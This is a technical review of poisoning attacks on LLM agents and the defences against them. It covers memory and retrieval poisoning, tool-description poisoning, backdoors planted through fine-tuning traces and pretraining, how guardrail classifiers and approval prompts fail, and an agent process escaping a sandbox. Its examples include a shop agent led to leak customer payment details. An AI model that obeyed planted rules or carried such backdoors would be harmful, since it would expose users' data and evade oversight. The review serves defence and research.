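Many agents save notes between sessions or search a collection of documents before they answer. Poisoned text in such a store outlives the session in which it arrived, although the weights stay the same. Let M be the store and R(u, M) the entries that the harness retrieves for the user's request u. Leaving out the tool descriptions, the first context of a new session is then

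c₁ = s ⊕ R(u, M) ⊕ u

where s is the standing instructions. A poisoned entry in M does nothing until a request causes R to select it. It may sit there for months, like a backdoor waiting for its trigger.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), an early demonstration, planted entries in the memory or knowledge base of three agents, which handled simulated driving, factual questions and health records. When a request contained a certain trigger, the agent retrieved the poisoned entries and imitated the harmful examples in them. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although the poison made up less than 0.1% of the store. Performance on ordinary requests fell by about 1% at most.

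The paper calls this a backdoor, and the user would experience it as one, but the trigger acts on the search rather than on the model. Deleting the entries therefore removes the attack completely, provided that the agent has not copied them elsewhere. An owner can also read every entry in the store, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

AgentPoison's attacker had to write to the store and get the trigger into a request. *MINJA* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to write to the store directly. Its attacker was an ordinary user of a shared agent, who asked questions that led the agent to save harmful records, which later affected other users. Under favourable conditions, over 95% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, as did about 70% of the attacks that relied on those records.

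Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on health-records agents whose memory already held legitimate entries, and found it far less effective. This is probably because the harness retrieves only a few entries at a time, and legitimate entries crowd out poisoned ones. A new agent with an almost empty memory is therefore an easier target than one that has been in use for a year. The models in the study were small or dated, so its exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

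### The range of environmental tampering

Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, offer the broadest map of such attacks. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, sort them into six types by the part of the agent's work that each one targets. The evidence for the six is uneven:

| Type | What the attacker plants | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Instructions that software reads but people do not see | Demonstrated many times |
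| Semantic manipulation | Emotive or authoritative-sounding text that skews the agent's conclusions | Known biases in models; harm largely inferred |
| Cognitive state | False entries in memory or a knowledge base | Demonstrated in experiments such as AgentPoison |
| Behavioural control | Emails and other inputs that set off a harmful action | Demonstrated, with agentjacking a close relative |
| Systemic | False data aimed at many agents at once | Mostly conjecture at the scale that matters |
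| Human-in-the-loop | Misleading summaries, or so many approval requests that the person stops reading | Little studied |

According to Claw Times, Matija Franklin has said that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept. That may be true, but a proof of concept only has to work once. The worry about systemic traps is that one piece of false data could make a whole network of agents react together, and a small demonstration cannot establish that this would happen. The Decoder reports that the researchers themselves consider one category, apparently human-in-the-loop traps, still largely unexplored.

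For content injection, the paper cites WASP, a benchmark of web agents in which simple injections partially hijacked the agent in up to 86% of scenarios (Claw Times also gives this figure). WASP's developers found that agents often started the attacker's task but failed to finish it, which they called "security by incompetence". Such agents will become more dangerous as their skills improve, unless they also get better at resisting injections.

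Semantic manipulation is the hardest type to defend against in principle, because the planted text need not contain any instruction. A slanted product review can influence an agent without being an injection, and a filter that removed all persuasive writing from the web would remove most of what the agent reads. Claw Times reports the paper's claim that models, like people, tend to be swayed by how a question is framed. It is much less certain whether an attacker can reliably use this tendency to cause a harmful action rather than just a poor recommendation.

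### How well do current models resist?

Attack success rates varied widely in tests from 2026. Fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in Shaikh and Montaruli's July benchmark, which mostly tested tool descriptions. Tenet and Forever Security reported success rates from about 50% to over 90%.

Much of the gap probably comes from where the text appeared. A harness loads an instruction file as though the user had written it, so training a model to treat web pages and tool outputs as untrusted wouldn't necessarily make it treat the file that way. This cannot explain Tenet's result, because the injected text there arrived as tool output. But the fake advice matched the task, since the developer had asked the agent to fix errors and the report contained a supposed fix. An injected instruction unrelated to the task is easier to recognise.

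Shaikh and Montaruli used a fixed set of known attacks, which tends to make models look safer than they are. Security companies instead publish the attacks that worked, which tends to make models look more vulnerable than they are.

Neither approach measures what happens when an attacker studies a particular defence and keeps trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

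*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people attacked 22 agents and could learn from each failure. Just over 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. If each attempt independently had a 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. The competition's results were in line with this, as nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts.

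Developers have started to include adaptive attackers in their own tests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 when it worked in a web browser with added safeguards. The attacks came from a program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each scenario. The company said even 1% was a meaningful risk. Such a program is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but probably an easier one than a skilled person who invents new techniques.

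All three adaptive tests are about a year old, and the models have improved since. It is hard to say how much they have improved against a determined attacker, because the lowest attack success rates from 2026 come from fixed attacks and can't be compared with the older adaptive results. Even at the lowest of those rates, 0.4% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would give an attacker about a 55% chance of at least one success, and a fake error report takes almost no effort to send. Many odd reports would be easier to notice than a single one, which helps the defender a little.

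Sternberg advises companies that already run agents to list the agents that read outside data and examine those first. An agent that reads public error reports and can run shell commands would be among the first to examine, whichever model it uses.

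## How tool-description poisoning relates to training-data poisoning

Security writers use "poisoning" for tampering with training sets, tool descriptions, stored memories and searchable documents. The term accurately describes how bad text gets into both training sets and tool descriptions. An outsider supplies it through a channel the developer trusts, and the harm comes later, during work that looks ordinary.

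Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, while a poisoned tool description changes only the context the model reads. Using the word "poisoning" for both is misleading because it hides this difference, which determines how to clean up after each attack. It is more accurate to think of a poisoned tool description as a prompt injection that arrives through the software supply chain.

### One leak by two routes

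Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned traces to an agent's fine-tuning data and caused the kind of leak in which a shop's customer-service agent sends a customer's name, address and payment details to a stranger.

A tool description could cause the same leak. Suppose the shop connects its agent to an outside server, perhaps one that tracks parcels, and the description of one of the server's tools includes a false rule about handling customer records. The harness puts this description into the prompt at the start of every session. The next time the agent looks up a customer, it follows the rule and sends the data out.

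In the notation used earlier for the agent loop, an untampered agent chooses the action f(c; θ), where c is its context and θ its weights. Let a† be the malicious tool call, θ′ the poisoned weights and d the poisoned description. The two routes are then:

a† = f(c; θ′) for poisoned training data

a† = f(d ⊕ c; θ) for a poisoned tool description

Both attacks can produce the same tool call, so a log of the agent's actions may not be enough to identify which one took place. Both can also stay inactive until a particular input arrives, which for a backdoor is its trigger. In MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions by Wang and colleagues, about 85% of the cases in the paper's breakdown take effect when the user makes a related request, such as one about files, without asking for the poisoned tool.

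Removing a poisoned tool description mostly ends the problem. Once the shop disconnects the server, new sessions start without the false rule. However, a session already in progress still contains it, and the agent may have copied it into its stored memory. Disconnecting the server also doesn't recover the stolen data.

Deleting poisoned traces does not fix a model that has already learned from them. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of the nonprofit's security guide, notes that data checks cannot be applied retroactively to a trained model. The developer has to replace the model, retrain it from a clean starting point or try to train the backdoor away. In Boisvert and colleagues' tests, further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor.

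OWASP also describes a more drastic method called selective amnesia. The developer trains the model on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean sample. The developer does not need to know the trigger. OWASP reports that the method is about 30 times faster than training from scratch, but that figure comes from a dataset of handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence of how fast the method would be on a language-model agent.

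A reviewer who has the full text of a poisoned tool description can find the false rule in it, although harmless descriptions contain instructions too. Poisoned training data instead affects the model's weights, which are numbers that, as OWASP puts it, "make no sense to the human eye". Someone could have read the training traces before the model was trained on them, but an organization that downloads the finished model usually doesn't have the traces.

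A poisoned tool description reaches every agent connected to the server, whichever model the agent uses, though Shaikh and Montaruli found that some models are much more likely than others to follow it. A backdoor planted through training data reaches everyone who uses the poisoned model, and often those who use models fine-tuned from it, even if they only connect trustworthy tools.

A shop that discovers the leak could repeat the request with the outside server disconnected. If the leak continues, the description is not the immediate cause, and the shop should suspect the weights or the agent's memory. If the leak stops, the description is the likely but not the only possible cause. Syros and colleagues built a backdoor that worked only when the harness offered a particular tool, so removing that tool would stop the behaviour but leave the backdoor in place. The shop can easily distinguish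 a poisoned description from such a backdoor by reading the full description.

### Why the classifications disagree

Published classifications put poisoned descriptions in several different places, mainly because they sort attacks by different properties.

Wang and colleagues classify attacks by mechanism and call tool poisoning "a specialized form of Indirect Prompt Injection". The malicious instruction comes from a resource that the agent processes rather than from the user, and the attack works because the model treats that text as an instruction. A model that never followed instructions in such resources would be safe from both poisoned descriptions and poisoned web pages. They still argue for a separate benchmark because a tool description influences the model before any tool runs, while older benchmarks put the malicious text in a tool's output.

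The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST (2025) supports the same conclusion for a different reason. It separates attacks on training from attacks on a deployed model, and a tool description reaches the model after deployment. NIST says indirect prompt injection depends on the attacker's ability to modify outside information that enters the model's context. A tool description fits that condition well. The taxonomy doesn't use the name "tool poisoning", but this isn't evidence that NIST rejected it, because Invariant Labs introduced the name in April 2025, a month after the taxonomy came out.

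MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, groups them by the attacker's goal. It lists both "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" (AML.T0110) and training-data poisoning (AML.T0020) under persistence, which means keeping a foothold through restarts and other interruptions. Prompt injection is under execution. This grouping makes sense because the harness reloads a poisoned description in each session, whereas a poisoned web page has an effect only when the agent opens it.

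MITRE acknowledges in its entry that tool poisoning frequently enables prompt injection. It also uses "poisoning" for other lasting influences, such as instructions planted in an agent's memory, which it covers under *AI Agent Context Poisoning*. In this catalogue, the word largely describes how long an attack lasts.

The two attacks persist for different reasons. MITRE notes that behaviour learned from poisoned data may persist after the data is no longer accessible. A tool description's direct influence ends when the harness stops loading it. Someone who treats both kinds of persistence as the same could therefore retrain a sound model unnecessarily, or delete a poisoned dataset but keep using the model trained on it.

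MITRE's entry has also become broader. An older version, MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, described attackers compromising harmless tools that were already part of the agent's environment. The July 2026 version adds tools that were malicious from the start and distinguishes three places where the poison can be:

| Location | MITRE's maturity grade |
|---|---|
| The definition and instructions that the model reads | Demonstrated |
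| The code that carries out the call | Realized |
| The responses that the tool returns | Feasible |

MITRE grades the entry as a whole "Realized", but only the code category meets that grade. For that category, MITRE cites postmark-mcp, the email server whose code copied messages to its developer while its description stayed the same. The overall grade is therefore not evidence that anyone has caught criminals using poisoned descriptions.

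MITRE counts postmark-mcp as tool poisoning because the tool did something materially different from what it claimed. This is a reasonable definition of a malicious tool, but it groups together attacks that need different defences.

Truong-Le and colleagues avoid some of this confusion in their review by assigning each attack to one class, based on its decisive mechanism. An attack belongs with backdoors if a trigger activates implanted behaviour, even when the result is a tool call. It belongs with tool attacks if the attacker manipulates the tool's interface, and with prompt injection if the main failure is the model confusing data with instructions.

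Truong-Le and colleagues separate tool attacks from trained backdoors, a clear and useful distinction because a defender has to inspect a different component in each case. The line between tool attacks and prompt injection is harder to draw, because an attacker who poisons a description manipulates the tool's interface to make the model confuse data with instructions, as in prompt injection. Truong-Le and colleagues record the insertion point and persistence of each attack separately, so a reader who disagrees with an attack's class can still sort the attacks another way.

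Other classifications group attacks by who supplies the bad material. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, treats data poisoning and tool manipulation as the two most common ways to attack an agent's supply chain. Grouping attacks by supplier suits a company deciding which suppliers to vet. It also suits monitoring for unusual behaviour, which may not require knowing whether the cause is in the weights or in a tool.

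Sanna's experiment is an example of how loosely people use these terms. Sanna simulated data poisoning by putting three to five malicious examples into the agent's context, without training the model, and simulated tool manipulation by changing the tools' code rather than their descriptions. Detectors trained on data from one model were 92.7% accurate on that model but only 49.2% accurate on others, which is no better than guessing. Adding the model's identity as an input raised accuracy to 90.6%. Because the experiment covered only tampered contexts and code, it doesn't show that the detectors would recognise a backdoor in the weights.

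OWASP has more than one scheme for classifying risks. The 2026 edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications (OWASP, 2026) has separate entries for prompt injection, supply-chain risks, and data and model poisoning, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A poisoned tool description fits under prompt injection because of how it works and under supply-chain risks because of where it comes from. It fits under data and model poisoning only if "data" includes whatever the model reads.

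OWASP's development guide defines data poisoning broadly enough to include data that a developer adds to a model's prompt, such as documents from a company's files. It argues that these documents control the model's behaviour just as training data does, so they need the same protection. However, the guide puts MCP servers and skills, which it calls "supplied abilities", under supply-chain management.

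The argument is right about some protections, such as restricting who can edit the text and keeping a record of versions, which are sensible for training data, company documents and tool descriptions. Others do not carry over to tool descriptions, such as the guide's suggestion of adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, because fifty harmless tool descriptions do not cancel one malicious description in the same prompt.

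How an attack is delivered doesn't reliably show what type it is. Another entry that MITRE added in July 2026 covers an example. A downloaded model file can include the template that assembles the prompt, and an attacker can hide instructions in that template without changing the weights. The instructions arrive with the model, like a trained backdoor, but act through the context, like a poisoned tool description. Replacing the template would solve the problem, but retraining would not, because it changes only the weights.

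### When a poisoned description gets into training data

Tool-description poisoning can lead to training-data poisoning. If a teacher model follows a poisoned description in its context while a developer records its traces, its harmful actions can end up in a student model's training data and affect the student's weights.

Boisvert and colleagues demonstrated this with instructions in a tool's output and in web pages. No published experiment appears to do the same with a tool description.

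A poisoned tool description could plausibly corrupt training data too, because fine-tuning trains the student to copy the teacher's action regardless of which text caused it. But an attack that works through tool outputs may not work through descriptions, since the attack texts that Wang and colleagues moved from one to the other almost never worked.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the teacher obeys the description in a share q of the relevant traces, and the developer keeps all of those traces. Let p be the student's probability of obeying in the same situation. Fine-tuning then minimises

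−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = q, so a student that imitates perfectly obeys as often as its teacher did. If the teacher obeyed 36.5% of the time, the average attack success rate in MCPTox, so would the student. An agent that always takes its most probable action would obey every time if that rate were above one half and never if it were below. Real training is less tidy than this calculation, and the developer's quality filters would change q, but the result suggests that recording a poisoned description would not automatically produce a reliable backdoor.

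The result would also depend on whether the developer keeps the tool descriptions in the traces. If the poisoned description stays, the student learns to follow it when it appears. Disconnecting the server from the deployed agent should then prevent most of the harm, unless the student has also become more likely to follow instructions in other tool descriptions.

A developer might instead remove the list of tools, or replace it with the list that the student will use. The harmful actions would then remain in the traces without the text that caused them, and the student could learn to leak customer records as a normal part of the job. Developers use the same effect for harmless purposes in context distillation, where they train a model to behave as though it still had a prompt that they have removed.

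The attack would then be training-data poisoning in the full sense, and removing the server would no longer help. The attack would probably be easier to notice than a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the student might leak data during ordinary tests. But a reviewer who read the traces would find the leaks without any instruction to explain them.

This case is hard to classify by a single property. The attacker controls only a tool description, which NIST would count as control over a resource, but the lasting damage is in a model's weights. MITRE's entry on training-data poisoning can cover this case because the entry includes manipulation of data-collection processes.

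Developers should save the exact tool descriptions with every trace, or a hash of each description that points to a stored copy. A list of the tools used would not show whether a server had changed a description between recordings.

To test the attack, researchers would need to train one student on traces recorded with a poisoned description and another on clean traces from the same tasks. They could then test both with the original poisoned description, with a different malicious description and with no malicious description. If the first student leaked more data than the second only when the original description was present, disconnecting the server would still be an adequate remedy. If it also leaked more with no malicious description, the developer would have to repair or replace the model.

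## How the attack points compare in access and detectability

The table compares the published cases. "Knowledge" is what the attacker has to know about the victim's system beforehand. Malicious tool code falls outside the three attack points, but the table includes it because people often confuse it with a poisoned description.

| Case | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Where the content sits | When it acts | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it | What removes it |
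|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | Publishing pages that reach a training corpus | Nothing about the model or its training | Weights | When the trigger appears | As long as the model is in use | The developer, before training | A different model, or retraining |
| Poisoned traces | Supplying part of the fine-tuning data | The format of the agent's inputs and actions | Weights | When the trigger appears | As long as the model is in use | The developer, before training | Retraining from a clean model |
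| Backdoored base model | Publishing a model that others download | The format of tool calls | Weights | When the trigger appears | Through later fine-tuning, in tests | Anyone with the weights, but not the data | A different model |
| Tampered collection environment | Control of a page or tool that the teacher uses | What text the teacher will obey | Traces, then weights | When the same text appears again | As long as the student is in use | The developer, in the recorded traces | Deleting the traces and retraining |
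| Poisoned tool description | Running a server that somebody connects | Often, which other tools the agent has | Context, in every session | Once the model has read it | Until the user disconnects the server | Anyone who reads the full text | Disconnecting the server |
| Malicious tool code | Publishing a package | Nothing about the model | The program that runs the call | At each call | Until the user uninstalls it | Anyone with the code | Uninstalling the package |
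| Poisoned file, page or log | Writing where the agent will read | What the agent reads and can do | Context, after the agent opens it | When the agent reads it | Usually one session | The user or the service's operator | Deleting the text and undoing its effects |
| Poisoned memory | Getting text into the agent's notes | What later requests will retrieve | The memory store | When the harness retrieves it | Until the owner deletes it | The store's owner | Deleting the entry and its copies |

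Keeping a system's details secret gives little protection at any attack point. Hu and colleagues assume the attacker knows neither the model's design nor the format of its prompts. Boisvert and colleagues assume the attacker knows which actions the harness accepts, because a harness rejects malformed calls. But an attacker can look these up, since agent frameworks publish their formats for developers.

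### Does more access make an attack harder to detect?

The rule sounds plausible because insiders can usually hide things better than strangers. If it held, a company could concentrate on its closest suppliers and worry less about the public.

The table shows no consistent relationship between how much access an attack needs and how easy it is to detect. Anyone can publish a poisoned web page, but once a model has been trained on it, the poison is in weights that a person cannot read. Supplying poisoned traces requires a business relationship with the developer, who can then search the few thousand traces it receives. Poisoning a tool description takes little access, but anyone who opens the full text can read what was added.

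Detectability depends largely on whether the poisoned text can still be read when somebody checks. Training turns text into weights, so a reader has to catch poisoned training data before training starts. A tool description, log entry or saved note stays readable for as long as it can do harm.

The model publisher in the table is an exception to the rule even if effort counts as access. A publisher needs only one successful upload, and the resulting backdoor is about as hard to find as one planted in pretraining. The pretraining attack does fit the rule on this definition, because it is hard to detect and its 92.7% success rate took about half a million documents, which nobody has shown an outsider can place.

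The attack points also differ in how long an inspection stays valid, regardless of how easy they are to examine. Downloaded weights are hard to examine, but a test result still applies next year if the file's hash is the same. Unless the user has pinned a tool description, the server can replace it the day after an inspection, even though the text is easy to examine.

### What the research literature covers

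Truong-Le and colleagues published the broadest review of attacks and safeguards in November 2026. They screened 186 sources, with a cutoff in July, and kept 98. From these they extracted 284 attacks and 452 safeguards. Their most common pairings of insertion point and activation condition were:

| Where the attacker inserts the content | What activates it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description or input format | The agent selects or calls a tool | 33 |
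| Outside content, such as a web page | The agent processes it immediately | 28 |
| Skill package | Code runs or a program is built | 22 |
| Tool output | The agent processes it immediately | 18 |
| Message between agents | Another agent receives it | 16 |
| Prompt | The agent processes it immediately | 14 |
| Weights, or files supplied with them | A trigger appears | 13 |
| Skill package | The user installs, loads or updates it | 11 |
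| Memory | The agent recalls it | 10 |

When an agent processes poisoned content immediately, a defender has almost no time to inspect it. In the other cases the defender has more time, but this helps only if they can read the content. A poisoned memory entry and a backdoor may both go unused for weeks, but the memory entry is stored in plain text, while the backdoor is in the model's weights, which are much harder to inspect.

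The safeguards are much less thoroughly tested than the attacks. Researchers had tested only 278 of the 660 pairs of safeguard and attack. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection strong in 32 of the tested pairs (fewer than 5% of all 660), partial in 107 and limited in 139. Strong protection means that the safeguard addressed the attack's core mechanism and the attack rarely succeeded under the test conditions.

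Of the 452 safeguards, 247 are meant to prevent an attack and 141 to detect one. Another 48 limit the damage, 14 repair what the attack changed, and only 2 concern recovery, such as reconstructing what happened and revoking access.

How far can these counts be trusted? Two people coded the sources independently. On attacks that both had recorded, they chose the same class 78.6% of the time. The usual correction for chance is

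κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ was 0.75, which is good. For the type of safeguard, agreement was 69.1% but κ only 0.41, because two coders who both label most safeguards "preventive" will often agree by accident. They agreed on which component a safeguard protects only 40.9% of the time.

A larger uncertainty is what counts as one attack. Together, the coders' first lists contained 367 different attack records, only 164 of which were on both lists. The coders resolved the differences by returning to the sources, but another team could easily reach a total other than 284. The shortage of recovery safeguards is more certain, since even ten times as many would be under 5% of the total.

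Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often attacks happen. Tool attacks are the largest class, with 70 of the 284, but that may only be because tools are popular and convenient to experiment on.

### Checks before use

A developer or user who finds the poison before using a dataset, tool or model avoids the harm altogether, but they have to judge the material without seeing what it will do. Guardrail models missed most poisoned traces for this reason, and a scanner of tool descriptions missed more than half of its test attacks, even though both had text to inspect.

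*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tested whether a language model could detect backdoors from a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. The backdoors made a small model write code that sent its requests to a different place. Judging one model at a time, the reviewing model flagged 2 of 17 backdoored models and none of 21 clean ones. It often identified the changed output but reported a backdoor only when it also found the trigger. When given pairs of models to compare, it succeeded on all 17.

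Somebody who has downloaded one unfamiliar model is in the first situation. The lack of false alarms on 21 clean models is encouraging, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 13%. The paper also cites an auditing agent that could read the fine-tuning data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. At a threshold that gave 1% false positives, it flagged 56.2% of its audits of harmful fine-tunes. These rates are rough because the test covered only eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes, but access to the data and the original model probably helps a lot, so buyers could reasonably ask suppliers for both.

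### Why normal task performance reveals little

Many organisations test an agent by giving it ordinary work. Suppose a trigger appears in a share ε of the tasks, and the agent completes a share s of the normal tasks and s† of the triggered ones. Its overall score falls by

ε(s − s†)

Either factor can make this close to zero. The tester doesn't know the trigger, so ε is usually zero or tiny. If the trigger appeared in one task out of 1,000, an agent that failed every triggered task would lose at most 0.1 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error of about 2.6 points for the scores that Boisvert and colleagues report for their retail agents.

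The other factor is small when the malicious action doesn't interfere with the work. An agent that leaks a customer's address and then changes the order correctly has still completed its task. Boisvert and colleagues also tried a backdoor that sent a web agent to the attacker's site. The attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, against 17.5% for a comparable agent trained on clean data. A performance test can catch this kind of attack if the test includes the trigger.

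Training for better performance can also leave the attack in place. The revised version of Boisvert and colleagues' paper adds a reinforcement-learning run on 200 clean retail tasks, starting from a poisoned model and using a reward that did not account for the leak. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

### Judging actions during use

Hu and colleagues favour checking the agent's actions because this works whatever the trigger is, but the checker has to know the user's goal and the task's history.

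The easiest defense is to tell the agent to be careful. *CARI* (2026) tested this on coding agents that encountered malicious requests in the output of failing tests. With a general warning about such text, attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy that listed forbidden kinds of action cut these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of similar harmless requests. A backdoored model may also ignore such a policy, since its training can override the prompt.

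Another option is to have a second model supervise the agent. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of several such defences. One roughly tripled the running time and another nearly doubled it. They also reviewed 41 published defences and found that 34 could not handle tasks in which the right action depends on something the agent reads while working, such as a project's configuration file. These defences treat the user's request as the only legitimate source of instructions, which makes them safer but rules out a lot of ordinary work.

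### Limited permissions

A permission system outside the model does not rely on the model's judgement. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, treat every tool call as an untrusted request. The agent proposes a call and states its purpose. A separate program then checks the call against a written policy:

- Is the tool allowed for this purpose?
- Has the agent completed any required earlier steps, such as checking a balance before a payment?
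- Do sensitive inputs, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source?

If the call passes, the program issues a signed permission for that action alone. In the example bank policy, the permission covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. A gateway verifies the permission before the tool runs.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without the system | Attack success with it | Harmless tasks lost |
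|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Each check takes less than a fifth of a millisecond, so the main effort is in writing the policy. The researchers wrote theirs by hand from the benchmark's tools and its list of user tasks. A company rarely has a complete list of what its staff will ask for, so its policy would probably block more legitimate work or leave more gaps. Some of the remaining attacks exploited such gaps, where the policy had not marked an input as sensitive or a source as untrusted. Others targeted the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls cannot cover. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

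Results for Progent, a similar system, show how much the choice of tasks matters. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that an agent using it completed 68% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. In tests by Wang, Li and colleagues, which focused on tasks that depend on what the agent reads, the figure was below 30%. The two teams used different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a loss of two to seven points is optimistic for open-ended work.

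These benchmarks contain prompt injections, so the results may not apply to backdoors. An address that a model memorised in training comes from neither the user nor an untrusted page. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe their rule in two ways. One rejects a sensitive input whose only support is untrusted content, which might let a memorised address through. The other requires support from a trusted source, which would stop it. A company worried about backdoors should require the stricter version, which still needs testing on a backdoored agent.

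### Isolation

Isolation limits what an action can reach, even when the action passes every check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews several isolation designs, including IsolateGPT, which keeps outside components apart and lets them interact only through controlled channels. IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the running time of most test queries.

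Maintaining a sandbox may be a bigger burden than the slowdown it causes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxing is safe but each new capability needs configuring. An agent that can install packages, query a database and send email needs an opening in the sandbox for each, and stolen data can leave through any of them. The postmark-mcp package, for instance, leaked emails through the user's own email service. Isolation also fails if the agent can start a process outside the sandbox, as Codex did in Forever Security's tests.

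### Confirmation of risky actions

Asking a person to approve an action can in principle stop misbehaviour whatever its cause, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts.

The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused. Using both would have caught 89.6%, only slightly more than the classifier alone.

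Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own code. Still, the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what it would do.

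An outside company's test gives only weak evidence that the classifier stops prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts against three recent Claude models succeeded with the classifier on, but the average success rate with no safeguards was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative because it inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the request was ambiguous.

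People do better at reviewing larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many of those rejections are surely about quality rather than security, but they suggest that people read the plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, recommends confirming the goal before work starts, letting low-risk actions proceed, asking the user about risky ones and forbidding a few. That seems a better use of people's attention than prompting them for every command.

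### Logs and recovery

Investigators need a record of what the agent did, but often there isn't one. Only 20% of the developers in that study logged or audited their agents' actions.

Matsuoka recommends cutting off the agent's access before looking for the cause, by revoking its credentials, blocking outgoing connections and making shared storage read-only. These steps work even if nobody knows where the poison is. Investigators can then compare the model, prompt templates, tools, skills and memory with known good copies, using logs stored where the agent could not alter them. Replacing the model does not end the incident, because any of the other components may contain the cause.

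Clearing the conversation is not enough either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this does not undo file changes or requests already sent. The paper also cites an audit in which discarded text still affected a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases because the server running the model had kept its stored computations.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks on the files that hold an agent's state. Ordinary backups could repair simple corruption, but only protected backups, which the agent could not reach, survived an attack that also destroyed backups. The protected backups restored the files exactly after all eight attacks tested. Restoring from them also erased legitimate changes made since the last backup.

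The defender has to know which backup is clean. In *ElephantAgent* (2026), the harness kept a verified history of each change to the agent's context, and a language model searched it for the point where a malicious instruction had entered. The model found the right step in all 10 trials, and the system restored the state from just before it. Without this protection, the instruction persisted every time. Ten trials of one attack are a small test, and the method does not restore files in the user's workspace. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that, more generally, recovery reaches only the copies and summaries of the bad material that somebody has found.

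Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause damage. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent may word a repeated payment request slightly differently, so the bank treats it as new and pays again. The harness therefore needs a separate record of actions that cannot be undone. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offer any form of rollback.

A backdoor from pretraining is the hardest to reverse by restoring an earlier saved copy of the model. Hu and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents at random through the corpus, so almost every saved copy had already been trained on some of them. The developer would have to retrain from scratch on a cleaned corpus, assuming anyone could identify the documents to remove.
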